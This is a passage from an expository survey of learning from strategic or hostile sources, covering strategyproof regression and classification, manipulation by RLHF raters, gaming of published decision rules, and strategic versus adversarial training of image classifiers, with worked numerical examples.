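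### Charging sources for their influence

With payments, the learner can use any loss function and still choose the function with the lowest total error. The standard method in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each source for the error that the result causes everyone else. A source's total cost is then its own error plus the others' reported errors. The learner minimises this sum when the source is honest, so no lie can reduce it.

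Suppose each unit of squared error costs Ana, Ben or Cleo €1, and the organiser uses the average of their reports. If Cleo reports honestly, the result is 5. Her own error costs her €16, and she pays €9 for Ana's and €1 for Ben's, for a total of €26. If she reports 21, she gets the 9 hours she wants but pays €49 for Ana's error and €25 for Ben's, for a total of €74. The organiser can refund any amount that does not depend on Cleo's report. One natural choice is €2, the combined cost of Ana's and Ben's errors if Cleo had not taken part, so that she pays only for the extra error she causes.

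VCG does not stop sources from colluding. If Ana wants 0 hours and Ben and Cleo both want 9, honest requests give 6 hours, and Ben and Cleo each have a total cost of €13.50 after the refund. If Ben and Cleo both ask for 12, they get 8 hours and their total cost falls to €9 each, because each one's exaggeration lowers the other's bill. Dekel and colleagues add that payments are often impractical on the internet, and that VCG fails when finding the best function takes too long, as it does for many of the classes where minimising disagreement is slow.

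### Other strategyproof regressions

Chen and colleagues looked for other strategyproof ways to fit a line or, with several inputs, a hyperplane. They show that minimising absolute error stays group strategyproof even if the learner gives some sources more weight or adds a convex penalty for complicated functions.

Their second family extends the resistant line, a method from statistics. The delivery company could divide its couriers into those with small vehicles and those with large ones, and choose the line that has half of each group's reports on either side. Two different lines cross at most once, so if lies change the line, the new one is higher, or lower, for everybody in at least one group. Suppose it is higher for all the large vehicles. It still divides their reports in half only if some courier whose true number was on or below the old line reported a higher one. That courier now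 has a load even further above what they wanted.

Small changes to these rules can make them manipulable. For single numbers, the rule remains strategyproof if the learner replaces the median with any other percentile. But Chen and colleagues found a counterexample showing that the corresponding form of regression, which puts a chosen share of the reports below the line, is not always strategyproof. They also found counterexamples to Perote and Perote-Peña's 2004 theorem about a broad family of rules for fitting lines.

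Chen and colleagues prove that the squared error of any strategyproof regression can be at least twice that of least squares on the same honest data. The proof varies one courier's true number, Y, and keeps all the other reports at zero. Under any strategyproof rule, this courier's load equals Y when Y is between two limits, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. Chen and colleagues choose the vehicle sizes so that the best line through Y has a squared error of Y², while the least-squares line, which misses Y to fit the zeros more closely, has an error of Y²/2.

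If the upper limit is above zero, take Y equal to it. The rule then fits Y exactly and has twice the minimum error. If the upper limit is zero or less, take Y = 1. The courier's load is then at most zero, so the squared error is at least 1, which is again at least twice the minimum.

Hossain and Shah note that the worst-case ratio for minimising absolute error grows in proportion to the number of sources. But the ratio is measured against least squares on honest data, and a learner that uses least squares may not receive honest data.

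### Choosing between two labels

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies yes-or-no labels. In its simplest case, the learner has to give every input the same label, and each source wants that label to match as many of its own labels as possible. For example, a committee uses the number of supporters in each department to decide whether teaching assistants should continue a strike.

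| Department | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4 | 6 |
| Physics | 10 | 0 |
| Law | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

If the committee counts everyone, the strike continues, which disappoints six of the ten historians. If the history representative reports that all ten oppose it, the count becomes 12 to 18 and the strike ends, which disappoints only four.

Meir and colleagues' solution, projected majority, counts every department as unanimous. History and law then count as 20 against and physics as 10 in favour, so the strike ends. The history representative can no longer gain by exaggerating. The decision goes against 16 people instead of the minimum of 14, a ratio of about 1.1.

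The ratio can approach three. Suppose there are two departments with 101 people each. One has 51 in favour and 50 against, and the other is entirely against. Projected majority gives a tie at 101 to 101. If ties are broken in favour of the strike, the decision goes against 151 people, when the alternative would have gone against only 51.

No deterministic strategyproof rule can avoid this. Consider three versions of the data:

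| | Department A (for, against) | Department B (for, against) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 101, 0 | 50, 51 |
| Version 2 | 101, 0 | 0, 101 |
| Version 3 | 51, 50 | 0, 101 |

Department B prefers to end the strike in both versions 1 and 2, and only its own numbers differ between them. If the rule gave different results, B could report whichever numbers ended the strike, so the results must be the same. The same argument applied to department A shows that versions 2 and 3 must have the same result. The decision therefore goes against 151 people in version 3 if the strike continues in all three versions, or in version 1 if it ends in all three. The minimum in both version 1 and version 3 is 51.

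A randomised rule can reduce the worst-case ratio to two, on average over its random choices. It counts each department as unanimous and chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square of its total. In the example with three departments, the totals are 10 and 20, so the strike ends with probability 400/500, or 80%. Probabilities proportional to the totals would also be strategyproof, but they give a small minority too much influence. If nine departments of 101 people were entirely against continuing the strike and one were split 51 to 50 in favour, that rule would continue it 10% of the time and disappoint, on average, 2.8 times the minimum number of people, compared with 1.2 times when the totals are squared.

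### Letting a random source decide

A learner usually has more than two rules to choose from. Meir and colleagues show that the learner can still do well if all the sources label the same inputs. For example, a company might train a spam filter by asking its managers to label the same 1,000 emails. The head of sales might label every sales announcement as legitimate because she expects her colleagues to mark too many of them as spam.

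Under random dictatorship, the learner picks one manager at random and outputs the rule in the class that best fits that manager's labels. Managers have no reason to lie, because their labels matter only if they are picked, and the learner then chooses the rule that fits those labels best. With n managers of equal weight, the average error is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum for any class of rules.

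The bound follows from adding up disagreements. Let c be the best rule for the managers as a whole, and let aᵢ be the share of emails on which c differs from manager i's labels. The learner's rule for manager i differs from those labels on at most a share aᵢ, since the learner could have chosen c, so it differs from c on at most 2aᵢ. It therefore differs from any other manager j's labels on at most 2aᵢ + aⱼ. Averaging these bounds over every choice of i and j, including i = j, gives 3 − 2/n times the average of the aᵢ. With ten managers and a minimum error of 5%, the average error is at most 14%.

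Meir and colleagues report that for some classes no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. Deterministic rules have much worse guarantees. Always following the manager with the most weight guarantees a ratio of at most 2n − 1, or 19 for ten managers. For some classes, every deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio that grows in proportion to n.

These guarantees concern the emails that the managers label. If the managers care about all future email, no rule that learns from a sample is strategyproof, even with a single manager. A manager who considers most email spam might by chance receive a sample of mostly legitimate messages, and would then get a better filter by lying. Meir and colleagues therefore need further assumptions about behaviour. If people are honest whenever they cannot gain by lying, (50/ε²) ln(10n/ε) labels from each of n sources are enough to choose between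 two constant rules with an excess error of at most ε. For ten sources and an excess error of 10 percentage points, this is about 35,000 labels each.

Each person needs to label only one input if people always use a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, when they have one. The learner can then ask everyone to label the same input, and each person will give the label they want for the whole population, even if it is wrong for that input. The result is a vote between the two rules, and the learner does not need honest labels.

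### When the rule rewards lying

Most regression methods used in practice are not strategyproof. Hossain and Shah studied what happens if people know the method fully, face limits on what they can report, and keep adjusting their lies until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing theirs. For least squares and a broad group of similar methods, they prove that an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium produces the same fitted function.

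If requests for workshop hours must be between 0 and 21, Cleo still asks for 21, but Ana and Ben now ask for 0. The average is 7, compared with 5 if everyone is honest. Ana and Ben want fewer than 7 hours and Cleo wants more, but all three requests are already at the limits.

One of Moulin's strategyproof rules gives the same result, 7, by taking the median of the honest requests (2, 4 and 9) and the fixed numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21. Hossain and Shah prove that every method in their group has a strategyproof rule that produces its equilibrium result from honest reports. So when sources understand least squares well enough to reach the equilibrium, a learner that uses it gets no better result than it could have had with a strategyproof rule, and it does not find out what anyone wanted.

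Hossain and Shah show that in linear regression, the squared error in equilibrium can be arbitrarily many times the minimum. Because of the equivalence, the corresponding strategyproof rules have the same problem, so a learner still has to choose carefully among them.

### What a forecast adds

A learner often has its own estimate of the right answer. A retailer's head office, for example, has a rough idea of demand before it asks the shop managers. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, give the learner such an estimate, which may be wrong, and ask how much it can help.

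To choose a single number, their method first replaces each source's values with that source's median, as project-and-fit does. It then adds copies of the forecast to the list and takes the median. The learner sets a parameter γ between 0 and 2, and the number of copies is (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) times the number of values. The error is at most 1 + γ times the minimum if the forecast is correct and at most 1 + 4/γ times the minimum if it is wrong.

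With γ = 1, the learner adds one copy of the forecast for every three values. For example, 300 values get 100 copies, and at least 200 entries are on each side of the result. If the forecast is wrong, up to 100 of the entries on one side may be copies of it. At least 100 replaced values are then on that side, so at least 50 true values are too, and the ratio is at most 250/50, or five. If the forecast is correct but the result differs from it, all 200 entries on the side away from the forecast are replaced values. At least 100 true values are then on that side, and the ratio is at most 200/100, or two.

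Balkanski and Zhu prove that this trade-off is the best possible for deterministic strategyproof rules. They also show that forecasts are much less useful for classification once there are three or more possible labellings:

| What the learner chooses | Worst ratio without a forecast | With a correct forecast | With a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single number, deterministic | 3 | 1 + γ | 1 + 4/γ |
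| One of two labellings, deterministic | 3 | 1 + γ | 1 + 4/γ |
| One of two labellings, randomised (γ at most 1) | 2 | 1 + γ | 1 + 1/γ |
| One of many labellings, deterministic | order n | below order n | no limit |
| One of many labellings, randomised | 3 − 2/n | below 3 − 2/n | at least order n |

In the last two rows, a learner can do better than the first column when the forecast is correct only by accepting the figures listed for a wrong forecast. A learner that must choose among many labellings and does not fully trust its forecast may be better off ignoring it.

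### People who rate a language model's answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers. The developer fits a reward function that predicts their preferences, then trains the model further to produce answers with a high reward. Raters who disagree about politics or style have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

Standard RLHF also combines raters' preferences in a way that resembles a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a reason for raters to misreport. Suppose three raters rank answer A above B and B above C, while two others put B first, A second and C last. A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A falls to 6 points and B wins.

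*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods designed for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference for something nobody cares about. For example, a rater could pretend to love tables because the answers they prefer for other reasons happen to contain them.

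Their second result is that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof treats possible models as candidates in an election. A strategyproof voting rule either always picks the same voter's favourite or only chooses between two fixed candidates. Suppose ten raters each value a different answer at 1 and the other raters' favourites at 0, and all of them value an eleventh answer at 0.99. Picking one rater's favourite gives an average reward of 0.1, and choosing between two fixed answers may give everyone nothing.

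Random dictatorship does much better in Meir and colleagues' setting because of how they measure error. If one rule nearly matches everyone's labels, then everyone's labels nearly match each other, so no manager's favourite rule can be very bad for the rest. With rewards, by contrast, people can all like the same compromise while hating each other's first choices.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently, such as their length and formality. They estimate how much each rater values each feature, take the median across raters, and allow for uncertainty by assuming the least favourable values within the margin of error. A feature's median value is positive if most raters want more of it, so a rater who exaggerates how strongly they want it changes nothing. Estimation errors leave some incentive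 to lie, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons per rater. The model approaches the best possible one only if n grows faster than the square of the number of raters.

Other researchers use payments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to fine-tuning, and older peer-prediction methods can reward honest opinions even when nobody can check them.

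A developer that can check answers later can give more influence to accurate sources. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that repeatedly asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested and uses their answers to fine-tune a language model. Road sensor data later show who was right. The service averages the drivers' estimates, then adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that drivers who want long-term influence do best by reporting honestly.

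They measure performance by regret, the extra total loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver from the start. Their method's regret grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The median's regret grows in proportion to T, even if everyone is honest. If one driver always reports 95% for roads that turn out to be congested and two others report 60%, the median stays at 60% however often the first driver is right. Their method needs answers that someone can check, so it would not help with matters of taste. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that it assumes raters want to influence the estimated preferences, when they may care about what the final model does.

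### When some sources are hostile

Real data may come from both self-interested people and saboteurs. Under a strategyproof rule, honesty is the best choice for a self-interested source whatever the others report, even if some of them are saboteurs. If all 100 sources have some reason to influence the result but only ten are hostile, a learner with such a rule can set the noise rate η at 10% instead of 100%. This assumes that the other 90 tell the truth when lying would not help them, and that the saboteurs cannot pay them to lie.

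The rule still has to limit the effect of the hostile reports, and the median does this well. With 101 sources, ten of them hostile, the result always lies between the 41st and 51st of the 91 honest values, and the honest median is the 46th.

Projected majority also degrades slowly. Suppose hostile departments make up 10% of the people in the strike vote. The winning option has at least 50% of the weight, so honest departments with at least 40% of the weight support it. At least half of their members, or 20% of everyone, want that option. At most 70% of everyone are honest people who wanted the other option, so the ratio rises from three to at most 70/20, or 3.5.

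Random dictatorship is much more fragile, because it hands the whole decision to a saboteur with probability η. If there are h honest sources and r is the lowest average error that any rule achieves on their labels, its average error can be as high as

(1 − η)(3 − 2/h)r + η.

With ten saboteurs among 100 sources and r = 5%, this is about 23%.

The average also does not show how the errors occur. Suppose the 90 honest managers agree on every email and some rule fits their labels perfectly. Random dictatorship then returns a perfect filter with probability 90%, but with probability 10% a saboteur chooses the filter, which might be wrong about every email. Labelling more emails does not reduce this 10%, so random dictatorship does not meet the PAC criterion. Disagreement minimisation would make no mistakes on the same data, because the true rule contradicts at most ten managers on any email,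 while a wrong label contradicts at least 90.

The learner could use disagreement minimisation if it knew that the honest managers agreed, but when they disagree, this method gives them reasons to lie. Meir and colleagues conclude that for general classes, a strategyproof rule that achieves the best ratio has to pick a dictator at random. The learner could still give sources it distrusts a smaller chance of being picked, as long as it sets the probabilities before seeing the labels.

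### Combining robustness with strategyproofness

A rule can be strategyproof without being robust to saboteurs. Minimising absolute error gives no courier a reason to lie, but one hostile courier with a vehicle of very unusual size can control the slope of the line. Suppose 100 ordinary vehicles have sizes spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a saboteur's has size 10,000. If the line pivots at size 50, each unit of slope changes the ordinary vehicles' predicted loads by 25 units on average, or 2,500 in total, and the saboteur's by 9,950. The best fit therefore passes through the saboteur's report, however absurd it is.

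The resistant line has both properties. If the company divides 100 couriers into two groups of 50, saboteurs must make up at least half of one group, or 25 couriers, to move the line without limit. Statisticians designed the method to withstand outliers, and Chen and colleagues proved that it is also group strategyproof. In a brief overview of their work, they suggest studying the case in which only a few sources are strategic and the learner does not know which.

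The geometric median is robust but not strategyproof. It combines reports that consist of several numbers, such as positions on a map, by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Saboteurs cannot move this point arbitrarily far unless they supply at least half of the reports. As in the ordinary median, each report pulls with the same strength at any distance, but a source can sometimes gain by misreporting to change the direction of its pull.

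For example, suppose three people each want a depot at a different location: (0, 0), (100, 0) and (100, 100). If all three report honestly, the geometric median is at about (79, 21), which is 81.6 units from the third person's preferred location. If that person instead reports (85, 100), the median moves to about (71, 25), which is 80.5 units from the location they actually want.

Taking the median of each coordinate removes this incentive for people who want to minimise their distance from the result, and it still withstands saboteurs who supply fewer than half of the reports. But the combined result may be one that nobody wants. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero.

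## People who change their own features to get a better decision

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a problem in which people alter their own features instead of misreporting labels. It works as follows:

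1. The learner studies labelled examples and publishes a rule.
2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost.
3. The rule classifies the changed features. The decision is correct if it matches the label the person had at the start, because buying books does not make a child a better student.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1. People therefore change their features only if the rule would otherwise reject them and the change costs less than 2.

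Institutions often keep their decision rules secret to prevent people from changing their features to get a better decision. Hardt and colleagues object that secrets leak, that outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, and that the law sometimes requires transparency. Podimata notes, however, that people seldom know the whole rule, although most of this research assumes they do.

### Raising the cut-off

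Suppose exam scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, candidates deserve to pass if they score at least 50, and everyone can gain up to one point with a trick that teaches them nothing. If the learner publishes the correct pass mark of 50, candidates between 49 and 50 use the trick, and the rule wrongly passes 1% of candidates. If the learner publishes 51 instead, everyone who deserves to pass can still reach the mark and nobody else can, so the rule makes no mistakes.

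However, candidates between 50 and 51 have to use the trick to get a pass they already deserve. The learner also has to know how many points the trick can add. If it adds only half a point, everyone between 50 and 50.5 wrongly fails with a pass mark of 51.

Hardt and colleagues extend this method to many features, provided that costs are separable. In the simplest case, every combination of features has a price, and a person pays only the increase in price. If a book costs €10 and a chess trophy €50, a family can exchange five books for a trophy at no cost. The school then gains nothing by treating five books and a trophy differently, and any rule has the same effect as some cut-off on the total value of a family's possessions. The learner only has to find the best cut-off, allowing for what people will pay to reach it, and can do so quickly even if the true rule comes from a class that no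 fast algorithm can learn.

The resulting rule is nearly as accurate as any published rule can be, but even the best published rule may not be very accurate. If every family would buy enough books to fill an attic, the school learns nothing from counting them. When costs are not separable, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be NP-hard.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their approach was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

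### Everyone can move, but not far

Malicious and nasty noise limit the fraction of examples that an adversary can corrupt, but not how much the adversary can change each one. For example, an adversary can change a score of 0 labeled "fail" to a score of 100 labeled "pass". In strategic classification, everyone may change their features, but only as far as doing so benefits them. The training examples are usually clean, and people respond to the rule after it has been learned.

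In the exam example, all the candidates can cheat and the learner still makes no mistakes, partly because they all want to pass. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that gaming harms the learner only when the right decision is a rejection. A qualified person who games the rule is accepted, which is the right decision.

If every candidate wanted the wrong result, the learner could not avoid mistakes. Candidates with 49 and 51 could both present a score of 50, and any decision about a 50 would be wrong for one of them. The same is true of every pair of candidates two points apart on opposite sides of the true mark, so no rule could get the error below 2%.

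### The strategic VC dimension

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) allows each person to have a different preference, r, which measures how much they value a positive decision. It is negative for people who want to avoid one. For example, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people with paid leave wanted to qualify for a test, while some without it wanted to avoid one because they feared losing their income if they tested positive.

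The strategic VC dimension measures how rich a class of decision rules is once people respond to the rules. It is the largest n for which we can choose n people, with any features and preferences, so that the rules in the class produce all 2ⁿ combinations of decisions after everyone has responded. If the rules are pass marks and everyone can game their score by one point, the dimension is still 1, because anyone who can pass at a higher mark can also pass at a lower one.

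If the strategic VC dimension is d, on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples are enough to find a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner works out how each person in the training data would respond to each rule, then chooses the rule that would make the fewest mistakes. This requires knowing what changes cost and what people want.

Sundaram and colleagues show how much the dimension depends on the cost of changing features. When costs are separable and nobody is indifferent to the decision, the dimension is at most 2 for any class of classifiers. For linear classifiers, if any given change costs everyone the same, the dimension is at most one more than the number of features, which is no higher than without gaming.

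If some people find it harder than others to change their features, the dimension of linear classifiers can be infinite even with two features. For any n people, we can place 2ⁿ points on a circle, one for each combination of decisions about them. Suppose that, of these points, each person can reach only those whose combination includes a positive decision for them. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, and a classifier that accepts only that point's side of the line produces exactly that point's combination, because only the people with a positive decision in it can reach the point.

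Adversaries who always want the wrong decision are a special case of this model, with preferences of +1 and −1. Self-interested people can be harder to learn from than these adversaries. Sundaram and colleagues construct classes that have a VC dimension of 1, with or without such adversaries, but an arbitrarily large strategic VC dimension when people are self-interested. The strategic VC dimension can grow this large because some people want a positive decision much more than others do.

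Varied preferences can also make a rule harder to find. Suppose some linear rule makes no mistakes after everyone has responded to it, and any given change takes everyone the same effort. A fast algorithm can find such a rule if every unqualified person wants a positive decision at least as much as every qualified person does. For arbitrary preferences, the problem is NP-hard.

### Why fitting the clean data can fail

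Disagreement minimisation, the standard method under malicious and nasty noise, may do no better than guessing when people can change their own features. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) shows this with an example, adapted here to certificates. Half the applicants have a bronze certificate and are unqualified, and the other half have a silver one and are qualified. Nobody has gold, but everyone can forge a certificate one level above their own.

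A rule that accepts silver and rejects bronze fits the data perfectly. Once the learner publishes it, the bronze holders forge silver certificates and the rule accepts everyone, an error of 50%. A rule that accepts only gold would reject every example in the data, but it makes no mistakes once published, because the silver holders forge gold certificates and the bronze holders cannot.

Zhang and Conitzer's incentive-aware version of disagreement minimisation counts each rule's mistakes after people have made their best response to that rule, as Sundaram and colleagues' method does. Zhang and Conitzer prove that the number of examples their version needs is optimal up to a constant factor.

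They also study incentive-compatible classifiers, under which nobody can gain by changing their features. These classifiers are the counterpart of strategyproof rules for misreported labels. If person A can imitate person B, an incentive-compatible classifier cannot accept B and reject A. Such classifiers can therefore produce every combination of decisions only for a group whose members cannot imitate one another. The size of the largest such group limits the number of examples needed, whatever the concept class.

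For example, bank customers can hide savings by moving money to another account, but cannot show savings they do not have. Of any two customers with different savings, the richer can always imitate the poorer, so the largest group in which nobody can imitate anyone else has one member. An incentive-compatible rule has to accept everyone above some balance, so learning it only requires learning that cutoff. But a charity that wants to help only people with low savings cannot use such a rule.

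Using only incentive-compatible rules does not reduce accuracy if imitation is transitive, meaning that anyone who can imitate B can also imitate everyone B can imitate. Imitation is transitive in the hidden savings example but not in the certificate example, because bronze holders cannot forge gold. With the certificates, every incentive-compatible rule is wrong at least half the time, while accepting only gold makes no errors.

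### How a very simple class becomes unlearnable

If each person can make at most k different changes, gaming cannot make a learnable class unlearnable. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that the strategic VC dimension is then at most about d log k, up to a factor logarithmic in d, where d is the ordinary VC dimension. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 only triples d log k.

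When a feature is continuous, even people who can change it only slightly have infinitely many values to choose from. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (May 2026), Filmus, Moran and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that becomes unlearnable when everyone can move the same fixed distance along a line. Earlier examples of this kind needed more complicated moves or a different definition of error.

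A simple version of their construction has one rule for every subset S of the numbers from 1 to n. Each rule accepts only a few exact scores, and the decimals of those scores encode S. With n = 2 and people who can move by up to one third, the rules are:

| Subset S | Scores the rule accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | Rejected | Rejected |
| {1} | 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
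| {2} | 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| {1, 2} | 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

Without movement, this class is easy to learn. No two rules accept the same score, so one positive example identifies the rule, and no pair of scores can receive all four combinations of decisions. With movement, the person at 1⅓ can reach every score from 1 to 1⅔, so they get a positive decision exactly when S contains 1, whatever the decimals are.

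With n people, the rules can produce all 2ⁿ combinations of decisions, so knowing the decision about one person doesn't help predict the others. Filmus and colleagues combine such constructions into a single class whose strategic VC dimension is infinite, however short the distance people can move.

They also prove that this cannot happen if fixed formulas describe both the rules in the class and the changes people can make. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms, and the phrases "there exists" and "for all". For example, a linear rule with two features has the formula a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are adjustable. After people respond, the rule accepts x if there exists a point reachable from x that the original rule accepts. This condition is another formula of the same kind. Sets defined this way cannot have endlessly repeating patterns, so no such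 formula can extract arbitrarily many decimal digits, as the unlearnable class requires.

The condition covers linear and polynomial classifiers, decision trees and many neural networks, with most standard measures of distance. For a class with k adjustable numbers, the number of examples needed, when some rule makes no mistakes, is on the order of

(k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε,

where K depends on the class and the possible changes. The general proof gives no way to calculate K, but Filmus and colleagues obtain explicit bounds for formulas that use only "there exists", which include most practical cases.

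### When the learner sees only the changed features

It is reasonable to assume clean training data if people had nothing to gain from changing their features when the learner collected the examples. But a bank that retrains its model on last year's applicants may be using features that they changed to suit last year's rule.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a simple remedy is to accept everyone for a while. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the learner sees the original ones and needs no more examples than before. For a bank, however, this means lending to people who will not repay.

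Mistakes made during these trials count in online learning, where people arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary. Hutton and colleagues study a learner that occasionally accepts an applicant automatically and otherwise picks a rule at random from those still consistent with what it has learned. The learner shows each applicant the chosen rule before they respond. If some rule in the class makes no mistakes, the learner's expected number of mistakes over T applicants is on the order of √(T ln N), where N is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, the learner accepts about 2.6% of applicants automatically, and √(T ln N) is about 260.

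Randomness does not help in the long run. Hutton and colleagues prove that, over a long enough sequence, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to the number of changes each person can make. Cohen and colleagues had shown that mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of changes if the learner sees each person's original features before choosing a rule.

### When people really improve

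Some people respond to a rule by studying or paying off debts, which makes them better qualified. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same model of how people change their features but compares each decision with the person's label after the change.

For pass marks, this makes learning easier. The next table gives the error of several published marks when the true mark is 50, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people can move by up to one point, whether by gaming or improving, but move no further than they need to.

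| Published mark | Nobody moves | Everyone games | Everyone improves | Everyone wants the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 50.6 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 2% |
| 51 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 51.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When people improve, any pass mark from 50 to 51 produces no errors, so the learner can reach zero error from a finite sample. This is impossible in ordinary PAC learning of pass marks. The learner can publish the lowest passing score in the data, which works if at least one example lies between 50 and 51. About 390 examples are enough to include one with 98% confidence. As with gaming, the error does not include the effort of people who were already qualified.

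In an extreme case, everyone can improve to match anyone else. The learner only needs to find one qualified person and accept people with exactly those features, however rich the class of possible rules is. If people merely imitated that person and half of them were unqualified, the rule would accept everyone and its error would be 50%.

Improvement can also make an easy class unlearnable. Suppose people with scores from 25 to 75 are qualified, except at one unknown score b in that range. People outside the range can move to any score, and people inside it cannot move. If the learner accepts no more than 25% of scores, it rejects at least half of the qualified people. If it accepts more, it has at least a 50% chance of accepting b or some other unqualified score. In the worst case, everyone outside the range then moves to that score and remains unqualified. Either way, the expected error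 is at least 25%, whatever the sample size.

In ordinary learning, a mistake about a single score would not matter, because almost nobody has exactly that score. Here, half of the population can move to one wrongly accepted score. Attias and colleagues give a similar example of a class that is learnable when people game the rule, because its strategic VC dimension is at most 4, but not when people change for real.

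A learner can avoid this problem by choosing the smallest rule consistent with the data, provided one always exists. This rule accepts only people whom every other consistent rule also accepts. For pass marks, it is the highest mark that fits the data. If the true rule is in the class, the smallest rule never accepts an unqualified person, so anyone who changes their features to meet it really becomes qualified.

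Sharma and Sun (2025) prove in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* that this property is almost exactly what is needed. A learner that has to output a rule from the class can succeed for every distribution and every pattern of improvement if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and has a smallest consistent rule whenever the data contain at least one negative example. If a large sample contains no negative examples, nearly everyone is qualified, so any consistent rule will do.

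Rules that accept two separate ranges of scores don't meet the second condition. Suppose a score of 10 fails and scores of 40, 50 and 60 pass. One consistent rule accepts 40 to 50 and exactly 60, while another accepts exactly 40 and 50 to 60. Neither rule contains the other, and no consistent rule is contained in both.

Attias and colleagues also tested cautious classifiers on three real datasets and one synthetic one. These classifiers often made more mistakes at first, but their error fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as rejected people improved.

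### Training against attackers who want something specific

Computer vision researchers usually prepare for attackers who want the classifier to make any mistake at all. In adversarial training, they slightly alter each training image in the way most likely to fool the classifier, then train the classifier to give the right label anyway. Ehrenberg and colleagues compared this with strategic training, which uses only alterations that would benefit an attacker with particular aims. Both types of attacker can alter an image by the same small amount.

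They first measured how preparing a classifier for the worst case affects its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, an ordinary classifier labelled 93.1% of unaltered images correctly, but none when an attacker could alter them. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.5% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 79.8%.

Many attackers are less dangerous than this. When an attacker wanted one particular wrong label for each class, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the labels. Strategic training against the attacker's actual aims added 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

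A defender may know only roughly what an attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers against all attackers who want a mistake within a group, such as a dog labelled as a cat, or all those who want a mistake between groups, such as a dog labelled as a truck. They repeated this with GTSRB, a dataset of 43 types of road sign. These are the accuracies for one type of neural network, ResNet18:

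| Dataset and assumed aim | Training | Unaltered images | Attacker with the assumed aim | Attacker who wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, within a group | Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| | Strategic | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, between groups | Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| | Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| GTSRB, within a group | Adversarial | 90.9% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
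| | Strategic | 92.0% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| GTSRB, between groups | Adversarial | 90.9% | 73.0% | 53.9% |
| | Strategic | 92.0% | 79.1% | 49.0% |

Strategic training did better than adversarial training against the assumed attackers in every case. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was larger when those attackers wanted mistakes between groups. Attackers who want any mistake mostly cause mistakes within a group, because those are easier to cause, so adversarial training concentrates on attacks that attackers seeking mistakes between groups would not use.

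The last column gives accuracy when the assumption is wrong and the attacker wants any mistake. Strategic training was then usually less accurate than adversarial training, by as much as 12 points. The exception was mistakes within a group on GTSRB, where strategic training was more accurate even against unrestricted attackers. In principle, training directly against those attackers should give the best defence, so adversarial training apparently failed to find the best classifier in that case.

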